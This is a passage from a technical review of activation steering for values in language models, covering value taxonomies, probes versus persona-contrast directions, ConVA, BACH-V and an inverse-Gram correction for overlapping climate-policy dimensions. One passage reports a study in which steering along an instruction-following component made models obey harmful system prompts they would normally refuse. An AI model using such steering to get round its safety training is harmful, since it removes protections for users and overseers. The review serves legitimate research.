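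Ye and colleagues compared how well their structure and Schwartz's fitted the models' scores. Theirs scored 0.68 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect, against 0.56 for Schwartz's four broad groups and 0.23 for his ten values. It did slightly worse than both on a measure of error (0.12 against 0.10 and 0.11). Researchers usually want a comparative fit of at least 0.9, so none of the three structures describes the models well.

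They also checked the 123 values against 512 real conversations and found that each conversation involved 47.6 of them on average. They regard this as evidence that the list is comprehensive. But 47.6 is more than a third of the list, so the labelling is probably too loose to distinguish one conversation from another.

ValueLex, an earlier system, asked models directly for the words that best represent their values and treated words as related when they appeared in the same answer. It found three dimensions: competence, character and integrity. Ye and colleagues found nothing similar to achievement, self-direction or hedonism among ValueLex's words. They also found that its correlations mostly contradicted Schwartz's circle, and concluded that values can appear together without being related. The same objection applies to the merged climate dimensions. But the objection is awkward for Ye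 and colleagues to make, because they treat Schwartz's theory as the correct answer after arguing that a theory about humans may not suit language models.

### Representing values without naming them

In *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025) present UniVaR, a system that converts what a model writes about value-related matters into a long list of numbers instead of a set of named values. The numbers are meant to represent the values expressed. They trained the system on text from eight language models and evaluated it on 15, covering 25 languages. The training is self-supervised, so the system learns from patterns in the text and needs no value labels from people, although people still have to decide which text is relevant to values.

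*CALM* (2026), which describes a method for making language models more aware of culture, tests UniVaR on four benchmarks. UniVaR identified values with 16 to 22 per cent accuracy, compared with 1 to 8 per cent for GloVe, an older technique that represents words as numbers and was not designed specifically to capture values. UniVaR evidently captures information that GloVe misses, but it was still wrong about four times out of five.

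A system like this could help compare models or languages. It is much less useful to the environmental justice advocate, who can't tell which of the numbers to raise. She could collect texts that stress justice and see how they score, but she would then have named the value herself. The numbers also describe text that a model has already written, so finding a matching direction in the model's activations would take another step.

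### Searching for directions that change behaviour

Researchers can also search for steering directions first and work out what they do afterwards. A simple version looks for a vector that changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible when added at an early layer. A person then reads the steered text and describes the effect.

A more elaborate experiment on Qwen1.5-14B used adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that alter a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The experimenter trained the adapters to make the model's predictions differ as much as possible from its usual ones. At first this produced gibberish, so the experimenter changed the training objective to also reward confident predictions. The steering direction was the average difference between the activations with and without the adapters.

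The experimenter did this 20 times. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, described how the text changed under each set of adapters and, separately, under the direction derived from it. The two descriptions matched well in five cases. Three of the five directions had clear effects. One made the model ask more follow-up questions, another made it preach more, and the third made it show more empathy. A fourth direction added an extra character to the conversation and, when reversed, produced alliterative, poetic text. The fifth made the model mention more often that it was an AI.

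The search needed no list of behaviours, and the directions it found change what the model writes, which clustering doesn't guarantee. But only empathy resembles anything on a list of values. The training objective rewards any departure from the model's usual output, so a habit of asking questions can satisfy it as well as a concern for justice can. The prompts probably influenced the results too, because the experimenter chose settings such as drunk friends talking at 3 a.m. to draw the model away from its usual manner. Training on climate questions could yield directions closer to policy values, or it could yield more changes of tone and format.

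### Choosing from a longer list for each prompt

*VISPA* selects values for each prompt, rather than merging them, from a list of 31: Schwartz's ten values, six cultural dimensions such as individualism, seven moral theories such as utilitarianism and Confucianism, four concerns from AI safety, and four values that lists from Western psychology tend to omit (face, karma, honour and spirituality). The AI safety concerns include some that people wouldn't ask for, such as toxicity and harmfulness.

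An entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, scores how relevant each value is to the prompt, and the system keeps the top six. It then generates one answer for each value, steering towards that value alone. A language model produces the final answer by summarising all six, relying on the one that best fits a requested value, or using them to estimate how a population would divide between several options. Steering each answer towards a single value avoids the problem of adding overlapping directions, but the system has to generate six answers before the final one.

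The researchers call the system training-free because they don't fine-tune the language model. But they compute a direction for each value from contrasting examples, and the standard version also uses trained probes to set the steering strength. Every new value therefore needs a name and a set of examples before the system can select it.

*VISPA* tested its method on VITAL, a collection of health questions that raise conflicting values, and measured the percentage of relevant values that the final answers covered. With LLaMA2-7B writing the final answer, coverage was 35.9 per cent, compared with 20.8 per cent for the same model on its own and 23.1 per cent for Ethos, a method that prompts a model to answer as several personas. *VISPA*'s method had the highest coverage with five of the seven models tested. Ethos did better with the other two, both Qwen models, by about 8 and 5 percentage points.

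On a more general set of questions, with LLaMA2-13B, the two methods almost tied on coverage (30.3 per cent against 30.0 for Ethos) and on following a requested value (37.3 against 37.7). Steering reproduced the spread of opinion among people better, with a distance from the real distribution of 0.25 against 0.38, where 0 is a perfect match. Choosing values by relevance also worked better than choosing six at random, so the automatic selection contributes to the results.

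Even 31 values leave gaps for climate policy. Truthfulness is close to accuracy, and the intergenerational ethicist could use long-term orientation, but nothing on the list corresponds to cost-effectiveness. For the economist's question about nuclear energy, the system might substitute utilitarianism as the nearest value and produce an answer about overall welfare that doesn't compare construction costs.

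## Turning a value dimension into a steering direction

Steering with a named value requires a vector for it. Pan and colleagues compute two kinds of vector for each of their four climate dimensions. One is a probe trained to distinguish questions that involve the value from those that don't. The other is a contrast direction, which measures how the model's activations change when it is prompted to answer as someone who holds the value. They use the probes to check the dimensions and the contrast directions to steer.

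### Probes

A probe takes the activation h for the last token of a question, multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(u·h + b))

Here u is the list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The probe is trained with logistic regression, which fits u and b so that the probabilities match the yes/no labels as closely as possible. The probe predicts yes when p is above 0.5. Activations with p exactly 0.5 form a flat boundary, and u is perpendicular to it. Moving an activation along u is therefore the shortest way to change the prediction from no to yes, so u is also a natural candidate for a steering direction.

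In Llama-3.1-8B, u has 4,096 entries, but there are only 1,255 climate questions. With more weights than examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even random ones, so its score on the training questions would not show how well it predicts new ones. Pan and colleagues therefore used five-fold cross-validation. They trained each probe on four-fifths of the questions, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every question had been in a test set.

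They report the results as F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of the probe's yes answers that are right) and recall R (the share of relevant questions it catches):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 depends heavily on how common the label is. A program that answers yes to everything has a recall of 1, and its precision equals p, the share of questions with the label. Its F1 is therefore 2p / (1 + p).

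| Dimension | Share of questions | Probe F1 | F1 of always answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.4% | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Technology and economics | 38.2% | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Social justice | 27.6% | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Future ethics | 49.3% | 0.76 | 0.66 |

If these are F1 scores for the yes label, the accuracy probe does no better than a program that answers yes to every question. Pan and colleagues don't specify which version of F1 they used. Some researchers average the F1 for yes with the F1 for no, in which case the program would score about 0.48 and 0.93 would be an excellent result. Pan and colleagues attribute accuracy's high score to the distinctive vocabulary of technology and economics questions, but that explanation concerns a different dimension. A simpler explanation is that nearly every question has the accuracy label.

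The comparison also changes the ranking of the other probes. The social justice probe has the lowest F1, but it exceeds the always-yes score for its label by about 0.22, while the future ethics probe exceeds its own by only 0.10. Pan and colleagues attribute the low social justice score to the value often appearing alongside others. That may be part of the reason, but the social justice label is also the rarest of the four, which lowers F1 even when a probe separates positive from negative examples equally well.

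They also trained probes on the StackExchange questions and tested them on 3,235 climate questions from Yahoo Answers. The scores, in the order of the table, were 0.88, 0.71, 0.68 and 0.79, and the researchers report an average drop of 0.04 from one site to the other. These probes used activations from a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the table. The researchers also don't report how many of the Yahoo questions involve each value, so the always-yes scores are unknown.

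Pan and colleagues take the transfer as evidence that the probes detect values rather than the style of one website. They are probably right about style, but the probes could be detecting vocabulary. People write about "cost" and "poor countries" on both sites, so a program that only counted such words might transfer just as well, and the researchers didn't test one.

A good probe score doesn't confirm that the four dimensions are the right ones, since a probe could probably also learn whether a question mentions cars. Pan and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that the probes "validate" their list of values. In the finished pipeline, the probes affect only the choice of layer.

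### Contrast directions

A contrast direction comes from running the same questions under two prompts. Take the question about getting a landlord to install better insulation. For social justice, the model processes it once under a persona prompt and once under a neutral prompt, and the neutral activation is subtracted from the persona activation. Pan and colleagues do this for all N = 1,255 questions and average the differences:

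d_k ∝ (1/N) Σ_i [h(x_i, persona k) − h(x_i, neutral)]

Here x_i is question i, and ∝ means that the result is then scaled to length 1. Four dimensions require 6,275 runs if the neutral runs are reused. In each run the model only processes the prompt, which takes far less computation than writing an answer.

Both runs contain the same question, so the subtraction cancels most question-specific effects, such as those of insulation or landlords. If the remaining ones are independent across questions, averaging 1,255 differences makes them about 35 times smaller, because random errors shrink with the square root of the number of differences averaged. But averaging keeps anything that all the differences have in common, including the effects of having any persona, and these shared effects make the directions for different values overlap.

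Pan and colleagues say these directions capture how the model's state shifts when it generates text that emphasizes a value, but they don't specify which token's activation they use. If they use the last token of the prompt, as they do for the probes, the model hasn't generated any text yet, so the direction reflects its preparation to answer.

### A single pair or a principal component

The single-pair method, ActAdd, is the one that Turner and colleagues used with "Love" and "Hate". It leaves out the averaging:

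d_k ∝ h(positive prompt) − h(negative prompt)

This takes only two runs per value, but any quirk of the two prompts goes straight into the direction.

The third method comes from *Representation Engineering* (Zou and colleagues, 2023), usually shortened to RepE. It collects activations under contrasting prompts, as before, but uses their first principal component instead of their average. Let δ_i be the difference for question i and δ̄ the average difference. In the standard form of the calculation, the direction is the vector v of length 1 that maximises

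Σ_i [v·(δ_i − δ̄)]²

This can give a very different direction from the average. Suppose two questions have differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), so the contrast direction is (1, 0). Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which vary only in the second entry, so the principal component is (0, 1), perpendicular to the contrast direction. Without the subtraction, the principal component is (1, 0). Pan and colleagues describe their method only as principal component analysis on contrasting activations, so it isn't clear whether they subtracted the average.

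A principal component also has no natural sign, because v and −v fit the data equally well, so someone has to choose which end means more social justice. On Llama-3.2-3B, the social justice direction from this method has negative cosines with the other three (−0.22, −0.40 and −0.66), whereas on the larger Llama model all three cosines are positive. The direction on the smaller model may have the wrong sign. That would help explain why steering with it failed to raise social justice in particular, which Pan and colleagues attribute to a missing signal.

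### Choosing the layer and the strength

Pan and colleagues steer at the layer where the probes have the highest average F1, which is layer 14 in Llama-3.2-3B and layer 20 in Llama-3.1-8B. On the 8B model, the average varies by less than 0.02 between layers 12 and 24, so it gives little reason to choose one of these layers over another. F1 also measures how well a classifier can detect a value at a layer, and steering may have more effect at a different one.

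The strength needed depends on the size of the activations. To push activations by 15 per cent of their length, Pan and colleagues use a strength of about 20 on the 8B model and 26 on the 3B model, which implies that typical activations are about 133 and 173 units long. Strengths should therefore be divided by activation length before they are compared across models.

They also tried steering at one, three, five and six layers. The results differed by less than a point on a ten-point scale, so they chose the simplest option. However, they found elsewhere that this kind of scale was too coarse to detect the effects of steering, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

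### Nearly perpendicular, but not by chance

The probe and the contrast direction for the same value are nearly orthogonal. At layer 20 of the 8B model, the cosine between them is 0.093 for accuracy, 0.019 for technology and economics, 0.020 for social justice and 0.011 for future ethics. Even for accuracy, moving an activation 20 units along the contrast direction moves it less than 2 units along the probe direction.

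Pan and colleagues' own baseline doesn't support their conclusion that the cosines are no higher than chance would produce (p = 0.89). They sampled random directions in 4,096 dimensions and found an average absolute cosine of 0.012, with 95 per cent below 0.031. The cosine for accuracy is 0.093, three times that cut-off. It is also almost six standard deviations from zero, since cosines between random directions in this space have a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016.

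They also compared the probes with the single-pair and principal-component directions, which gives twelve cosines. Six exceed 0.031, whereas fewer than one would on average by chance alone. The cosines aren't independent, because each probe appears three times and the other directions resemble one another, but this dependence can't explain the values of 0.08 and 0.09.

The probes and contrast directions are nearly perpendicular. They overlap more than chance would predict, but the excess needn't come from values. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and two vectors computed from the same model's activations may share a little of this structure for reasons unrelated to accuracy or justice. Cosines between a probe for one value and a contrast direction for another are all below 0.06, as are the cosines for three of the four matching pairs.

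### Why the two kinds of direction differ

Pan and colleagues infer that a model detects a value in one way and expresses it in another. They draw an analogy with medicine, where the features that help a program spot a tumour on a scan are not the processes that make the tumour grow. They may be right, but their two kinds of direction are calculated differently and compare different things, and either difference could make the directions nearly perpendicular.

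Take the calculation first, with activations that have only two entries. Suppose that questions with and without a value differ by 1 on average in the first entry, which varies a lot from question to question (a standard deviation of 10). They differ by only 0.1 in the second entry, but it hardly varies (a standard deviation of 0.1). The difference between the averages is (1, 0.1), which lies almost entirely along the first entry. A classifier does better to rely on the second, where the difference is small but dependable. If both groups have normally distributed activations with the same spread, the best weights are

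u ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the averages of the two groups and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the entries vary, separately and together. Here Σ⁻¹ divides the first difference by 100 and the second by 0.01, so u is proportional to (0.01, 10). Its cosine with the difference between the averages is 0.10, although both come from the same questions and the same labels.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues described this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). A classifier may give a large weight to a sensor that picks up no relevant signal, just because it helps cancel noise from another sensor. Multiplying the weights by Σ converts them into a pattern that shows where the signal is. In the example, this turns (0.01, 10) back into (1, 0.1).

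Pan and colleagues found that different methods can produce very different directions from the same labelled questions. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, a related method that uses the formula above, gave similar directions, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.84. Directions based on principal components had cosines below 0.01 with both.

The direction also depends on which activations are compared. A probe compares different questions, some of which involve the value, under the same prompt wording, whereas a contrast direction compares different prompts on the same question. Suppose the activation is roughly the sum of a part q that depends on the question and a part s that depends on the prompt. Subtracting the neutral run from the persona run removes q, which contains the information the probe uses to distinguish a question about flooding in a poor district from one about battery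 chemistry.

To help separate these explanations, someone could average the activations for questions that involve social justice, subtract the average for the other questions, and compare the result with the contrast direction for social justice. Both directions would then come from simple averaging, so a low cosine between them would have to come from a difference in what they compare. Pan and colleagues computed such average differences when choosing a method for their probes, but they don't report how close these were to the contrast directions.

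### Steering with a classifier's weights

Other researchers have steered models with classifier weights, which suggests that directions good for detecting a value can sometimes produce it too. Even in the climate experiments, probe directions did about as well as uncorrected contrast directions on the smaller Llama model.

In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) introduce ConVA, a method that trains a classifier for each of Schwartz's ten values and uses its weights, scaled to length 1, as the steering direction. The classifier learns from pairs of short texts in which someone acts on the value or against it, rather than from questions that raise the value. GPT-4o writes the first text of each pair, then rewrites it to reflect the opposite value while changing as little else as possible. A hundred pairs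 are enough to train a classifier.

Any direction learned from examples can pick up their topic instead of the value, and matching the texts reduces this problem. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for unmatched texts with and without the value of security, words such as "digital" and "financial" appeared mainly in the texts with it, so a classifier could do well by detecting online banking. Only 3 of the 25 most frequent context words in each group appeared in both. With matched pairs, 17 did, and the words unique to the security texts included "safe" and "secure". The StackExchange questions are not matched this way, so a probe for social justice could rely partly on subjects that often come up with it.

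ConVA also sets the strength separately for each activation. It calculates the smallest push that would make the classifier's probability reach a chosen threshold P₀:

ε = [ln(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − u·h − b] / ‖u‖

With P₀ = 0.9, the first term is about 2.2. If an activation has u·h + b = −1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.27, and u has length 0.5, then ε = (2.2 + 1) / 0.5 = 6.4. ConVA doesn't change an activation that already exceeds the threshold. It also uses a separate model to check whether the user's input concerns the value, and leaves the activations unchanged if it doesn't. Pan and colleagues instead add the same vector for every question, even to answers that already stress the value.

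Jin and colleagues steer at every layer where the classifier is more than 90 per cent accurate, except the last five, where steering tended to make the text less fluent. They found that steering at several layers consistently worked better than steering at one. This is another reason to doubt the climate test that found little difference.

They report that ConVA controlled the ten values more successfully than the alternatives they tried, including a role-play prompt and directions based on average differences, and did not harm fluency. GPT-4o wrote the training texts and the test questions and also judged the answers, so the method and the test may both depend on GPT-4o's interpretation of each value. Three people checked 200 of the training texts and judged 95 to 99 per cent of them suitable, which gives some reassurance about the training data.

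ConVA's success doesn't transfer directly to climate questions, because its tests measure whether steering changes the model's position, while the climate dimensions concern only what an answer emphasizes. The tests ask the model to choose between actions, and steering succeeds if the answer puts the value first. When asked whether to celebrate traditional holidays at the expense of modern ones, the unsteered model gave pros and cons, while the steered model praised the traditional holidays. ConVA's directions probably include approval of the value as well as attention to it, because the negative texts in its training pairs show people acting against the value.

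Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) also steer with probe weights in *BACH-V*. They studied ten values, including equality, curiosity and patriotism, in six open models. They trained probes on GPT-4o's scores, which range from 0 to 6, to estimate how relevant each token in a text is to a value. The training texts discuss values in the abstract, but the probes also detected these values in stories about concrete events that never named them.

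Adding the probe weights to the activations changed how the models judged events and chose between actions, such as going on a treasure hunt or attending a piano class. It didn't change their judgments about whether an abstract description concerned the value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors in the model. A simpler possibility is that an abstract description, of curiosity for example, may leave little room for doubt, whereas the test with events excluded any that the model already judged clearly relevant or irrelevant.

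Neither study compares its classifier weights with contrast directions, so their results don't show whether the two would be perpendicular in either setting. But both studies train their classifiers on texts that express or describe values, whereas the climate probes are trained on questions that only raise them. If that is why these classifiers can steer the model, the gap that Pan and colleagues found comes more from their training examples than from a division inside the model between detecting a value and expressing it.

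### Values with and without a prompt

A contrast direction also depends on using a prompt to bring out the value. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, tested how much this matters. They took 26,334 opening questions that people had asked chatbots and had models answer them in two ways: with no system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation), and with one stating that the model held a particular value. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each kind of answer, the researchers computed

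d = average of h̄(r) over answers that express the value − average of h̄(r) over answers that don't

where h̄(r) is the average activation over all the tokens of answer r. They call the result an intrinsic direction if it comes from unprompted answers and a prompted direction if it comes from prompted ones. Unlike Pan and colleagues, they use the text the model actually wrote and check whether it expresses the value. A persona prompt that had no effect on a particular question would still count towards a climate direction.

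The intrinsic and prompted directions for the same value had positive cosine similarity at every layer, and both worked for steering. Han and colleagues chose the layer and strength by trying many combinations on a questionnaire about Schwartz's values, and kept the highest strength that lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by fewer than five points. On the English questionnaire, which uses a six-point scale, intrinsic directions raised the target value's score by 1.86 points on average and prompted directions by 2.44. The English directions also worked on Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean versions of the questionnaire, so they can't depend only on English words.

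The researchers then removed from each direction the part it shared with the other. The remaining part of the intrinsic direction raised scores by only 0.23 points, while the remaining part of the prompted direction still raised them by 1.31. The prompted directions therefore contain something extra that affects the answers. It seems to be similar for all ten values, since subtracting each value's intrinsic direction from its prompted one gave vectors with an average cosine of 0.476 between them.

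Han and colleagues suspected that this extra part was a general tendency to follow instructions. Steering along its average made models follow system prompts more readily, including harmful ones that their safety training would normally lead them to refuse. It also helped models follow an instruction to use a particular grammatical gender in an unrelated translation task. In the prompted condition, a model that expresses a value is also obeying a prompt, so the resulting direction mixes the value with following instructions.

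The same mixing probably affects the climate directions, perhaps more strongly, because they come from comparing a persona prompt with a neutral one. Part of what Pan and colleagues add to the activations may therefore have little to do with justice or future generations. Prompted directions also made the models' vocabulary less varied. Answers steered towards achievement with a prompted direction often used "achievement", "growth" and "goals", while those steered with the intrinsic direction used more ordinary words such as "work" and "project". A judge could decide that an answer stresses social justice because it keeps repeating "equity", even if it never discusses who would live beside the power plant.

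Intrinsic directions avoid the persona, but unprompted answers that stress social justice will mostly be answers to questions about social justice. Averaging them and subtracting the average of the rest would therefore mix the subject of the question into the direction. Running the same question under two prompts prevents this.

### The persona prompts

Pan and colleagues used 20 climate questions to check that persona prompts change the model's answers as intended. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 10 on each of the four dimensions. The table shows how much each persona changed the average score compared with a neutral prompt.

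| Persona | Accuracy | Technology and economics | Social justice | Future ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.65 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.10 |
| Technology and economics | −1.00 | +2.55 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| Social justice | −0.75 | −0.40 | +2.80 | +0.90 |
| Future ethics | −0.80 | −0.65 | +0.05 | +2.80 |

Each persona raised its own value most, by 2.2 points on average, and the other scores mostly fell slightly. The accuracy persona had the weakest effect, raising accuracy by less than the social justice persona raised future ethics. With only 20 questions and no margins of error, the small differences may be noise, but the three large effects of personas on their own values probably aren't.

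Pan and colleagues argue that the test shows the contrast directions capture a shift that is causal and specific to each value. But the test used only prompts, not steering. A model with a persona prompt can attend to the prompt's words at every layer and for every token it writes. A contrast direction compresses all of this into one average vector at one layer, which could lose the information that keeps the values separate. The test shows that the prompts are suitable for building directions, but only steering can show whether those directions work.

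The results also depend on the personas' wording. The researchers publish this wording only for the personas they used when they tested prompting as an alternative to steering. In that set, the persona for accuracy is a scientist who puts empirical evidence first, the one for future ethics is an intergenerational ethicist, and the one for technology and economics is "a technology optimist and economist", which already favors technology. If the persona behind the steering direction is similar, the economist who wants the construction costs of nuclear plants weighed against their benefits may get an answer that is more hopeful about nuclear power instead of more attentive to cost.

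Prompts alone raised social justice above the other values by between 8 and almost 43 percentage points, depending on the phrasing. Once the directions exist, steering is independent of wording, as Pan and colleagues present it, because a preference vector contains no words. But the directions were extracted from persona prompts, so they depend on how those prompts were worded. Nobody has reported extracting the climate directions again from paraphrased personas to see how much they change.

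Little manual prompt engineering remains. Users don't have to write a prompt for each request, and writing the personas and a neutral prompt for four dimensions takes perhaps an hour. The effect of this work on what each direction means matters more than the effort it takes.

Both the labour and the dependence on one wording can be reduced. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a plain description of a character trait and automates the rest of the work of finding its direction. Pan and colleagues consider its extraction procedure equivalent to theirs. Han and colleagues combined five prompt templates with 100 model-written variations of each value's definition, and picked one of the 500 prompts at random for each question. The quirks of individual phrasings largely average out, as those of individual questions do. Someone still has to write the description, and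 if a definition of technology and economics included optimism, all 500 prompts would include it too.

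## Why steering directions overlap and how the overlap is removed

The contrast directions partly overlap because they all include the effects of having any persona. In Llama-3.2-3B, the social justice and future ethics directions have a cosine similarity of 0.87, so steering along one moves the activation nearly as far along the other.

### The Gram matrix

The Gram matrix G contains the inner products between all pairs of steering directions:

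G_ij = d_i · d_j

The directions have length 1, so every entry is a cosine. For the contrast directions in Llama-3.2-3B, Pan and colleagues report this matrix:

| | Accuracy | Technology and economics | Social justice | Future ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Technology and economics | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Social justice | 0.54 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
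| Future ethics | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Suppose someone asks for more social justice and the operator adds 26 units of that direction, the strength used on this model. The activation moves 26 units along social justice, but also 22.6 along future ethics, 20.0 along technology and economics, and 14.0 along accuracy. In general, using the preference vector w directly as the coefficients moves the activation along direction j by

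d_j · Σ_k w_k d_k = Σ_k G_jk w_k

For a one-hot request for value i, this equals G_ji. Doubling the strength doubles the movement along every direction, so stronger steering is no more selective in activation space.

The condition number summarises the overlap in one figure, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of G to the smallest. Each eigenvalue measures how far the directions, taken together, extend along one of several perpendicular axes. Two directions with cosine c have an eigenvalue of 1 + c along the axis midway between them, which represents what they share, and 1 − c along the axis of their difference. For social justice and future ethics alone, the condition number is

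(1 + 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 14.4

Perpendicular directions would give 1. The next table shows the condition numbers for all four climate dimensions.

| Type of direction | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1.90 | 1.75 | 1.74 |
| Contrast | 24.37 | 16.37 | 11.78 |
| Single pair (ActAdd) | 14.15 | 11.45 | 10.73 |
| Principal component (RepE) | 7.77 | 11.33 | Not extracted |

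In all of these models, directions built from contrasting prompts overlap heavily, while probe directions hardly overlap. The researchers report cosines of 0.70 to 0.85 between contrasting-prompt directions on the 8B model, but their published matrices for that model include values as low as 0.14, so the overlap is less uniform than their description suggests.

Adding more values makes the overlap worse. On the 3B model, the condition number for contrast directions rises from 24.4 with four climate values to 157.6 with eight and 329.7 with all twelve candidates. The four medical dimensions have a condition number of only 5.3. The researchers attribute this to the principles of medical ethics having been written as independent ideas.

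### What the directions share

The largest eigenvalue of the 3B matrix accounts for 76.7 per cent of the total in the researchers' table. Their text gives 70.8 per cent, but the matrix entries agree with the table. All four directions contribute similar amounts to the shared component that corresponds to this eigenvalue, though accuracy contributes slightly less.

Pan and colleagues interpret the shared component as a general tendency to be opinionated. The similar proportions show that the directions have something in common, but not what it is. The shared component could also include the instruction-following tendency that Han and colleagues found in prompted directions, or changes in the tone and length of answers.

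One of the researchers' tests counts against their interpretation that the shared component makes the model more opinionated about values in general. They asked for equal emphasis on all four values without correcting for overlap, which produces a push almost exactly along the shared component (the cosine is above 0.99). If their interpretation were right, emphasis on the four values should have risen. It fell on balance, with a score of −0.65 for how well the result matched the request, on a scale from −1 to 1. The fall may have been small, because the score reflects the pattern of changes and not their size.

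A more direct test would use personas with no stake in climate policy, such as a sports commentator or a pirate. If the average activation difference for these personas also pointed along the shared component, the component would reflect playing a role more than having opinions.

### Cancelling the overlap

The correction follows from the formula for movement. Instead of using w as the coefficients, the method looks for coefficients α that move the activation by exactly w_j along each direction d_j. The movements along all the directions together are Gα, so the requirement is

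Gα = w

and therefore

α = G⁻¹w

The inverse exists as long as no direction is a linear combination of the others. Many pushes meet the requirement, because it fixes only four movements in an activation space with thousands of dimensions, and G⁻¹w gives the shortest one.

Take social justice and future ethics on their own, with a cosine of 0.87 and a request for social justice only, w = (1, 0). The coefficients are

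α = (1, −0.87) / (1 − 0.87²) ≈ (4.11, −3.58)

The movement along social justice is 4.11 − 0.87 × 3.58, which is 1. The movement along future ethics is 0.87 × 4.11 − 3.58, which is 0. The correction removes the part that the social justice direction shares with future ethics and enlarges the rest until it produces the requested movement.

Correcting the push so that it leaves future ethics unchanged lengthens it from 1 to 2.03. If an operator scales the push back to its original length to protect the quality of the writing, movement along every direction shrinks by a factor of 2.03, and the movement along social justice falls from 1 to about 0.49.

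With all four directions, the rounded matrix gives coefficients of about 4.7 for social justice, −3.1 for future ethics, −1.2 for technology and economics, and −0.1 for accuracy. At the original length, movement along the requested direction would be about 0.77 for accuracy, 0.57 for technology and economics, 0.47 for future ethics, and 0.46 for social justice. Accuracy loses the least movement because it overlaps least with the other directions.

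The correction also removes most of the shared component. The social justice direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.92 with that component, while the corrected push has a cosine similarity of about 0.14.

Pan and colleagues list the same strength for corrected and uncorrected steering, but they don't specify whether they shorten the corrected steering vector to match the length of the uncorrected one. If they don't, the corrected vector for social justice is more than twice as long, and some of the gain they measured could come from stronger steering. Their measure is the net steering effect: how often a judge model finds that the steered answer stresses the requested value more than the unsteered one does, minus the average of the same rate on the other values. On the 3B model, the correction raised it from 5.9 to 14.0 per cent.

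### A second derivation

Pan and colleagues also derive the correction from an objective that rewards the requested emphasis and penalises long pushes:

maximise w·(Mα) − λ‖Dα‖²

The columns of D are the steering directions, so Dα is the total push, and λ sets the size of the penalty. M is a table of effects on the text, in which each entry shows how much one coefficient changes the emphasis on one value. The solution is

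α = G⁻¹Mᵀw / 2λ

This derivation gives the inverse-Gram correction only if M is proportional to the identity matrix, but then each direction would affect only its own value and there would be no spillover, or unintended change in other values, to correct. If emphasis on each value instead depends on movement along its direction, as the case for correcting the overlap assumes, then M equals G and the formula reduces to α = w / 2λ, which is uncorrected steering. The requirement Gα = w is a better justification for the correction because it directly rules out movement along the other directions.

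### Exact movements and uncertain effects

The correction exactly controls how the activation moves, for any request and at any strength, but only at the layer where the push is applied. Later layers process the altered activation nonlinearly, so the emphasis on future ethics can change even if the activation hasn't moved along the future ethics direction.

The researchers tried to measure the effects on text directly by estimating M. They steered slightly forwards and backwards along each direction, had a language model score the answers from 0 to 10 on every value, and divided the change in score by the change in coefficient. For the contrast directions, the estimated effect of each direction on its own value was 0.031 for accuracy, −0.005 for technology and economics, −0.016 for social justice and −0.007 for future ethics. Three of the four directions therefore seemed to reduce the value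 they were meant to raise, and the estimated effects on other values were about as large. Across questions, the standard deviation of the estimates was almost twelve times their average.

They also tested a fuller correction based on these estimates. It replaces G with a version that measures how much each push changes the model's next-token probabilities. Its entries were around 0.0001, so inverting it magnified the errors in M about ten thousand times and produced coefficients with a combined size of 3.4 million. Scaled down to a usable length, the coefficients were 1.68, 3.01, 2.10 and 2.95, which pushes towards all four values at once. On five test questions, the fuller correction never did better than the simple inverse-Gram correction.

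Pan and colleagues attribute the failure to additive steering itself rather than a lack of data. They argue that a linear estimate such as M is accurate only for pushes below about 1 per cent of the activation's length, while useful steering needs about 15 per cent. They may be right, but they had also found that 0-to-10 scores were too coarse to detect the effects of steering. The effects are still unknown, though pairwise comparisons at full strength might produce a usable M.

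Curvature in the activation space could also make steering along a straight line unreliable. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct activations, to estimate the shape of the region that real activations occupy. For pairs of activations related to concepts such as power-seeking and wealth-seeking, they compared the distance along this region with the straight-line distance. The ratio of the two often differed substantially from 1, which they interpret as evidence that the region is curved.

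If so, a direction averaged over 1,255 questions may suit some questions better than others, and G would describe the overlap only on average. The evidence is indirect, however, because the straight-line distances are measured between the compressed activations, and an autoencoder that evenly stretched a flat region would also produce a ratio other than 1. Raval and colleagues report that, on two small models, steering along curved paths consistently worked better than straight pushes, which is a more practical reason to take curvature seriously.

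### Relaxing the correction

The correction amplifies small differences between directions, including any that come from errors in estimating them. It divides the part of a request along each axis by that axis's eigenvalue. In the 3B matrix, the largest eigenvalue is about 3.07 and the smallest about 0.12, so the correction multiplies the part along the smallest-eigenvalue axis by about 24 times as much as the part along the largest. With twelve values, this ratio is 330.

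A relaxed version limits this by adding a constant β to the diagonal of G before inverting it:

α = (G + βI)⁻¹w

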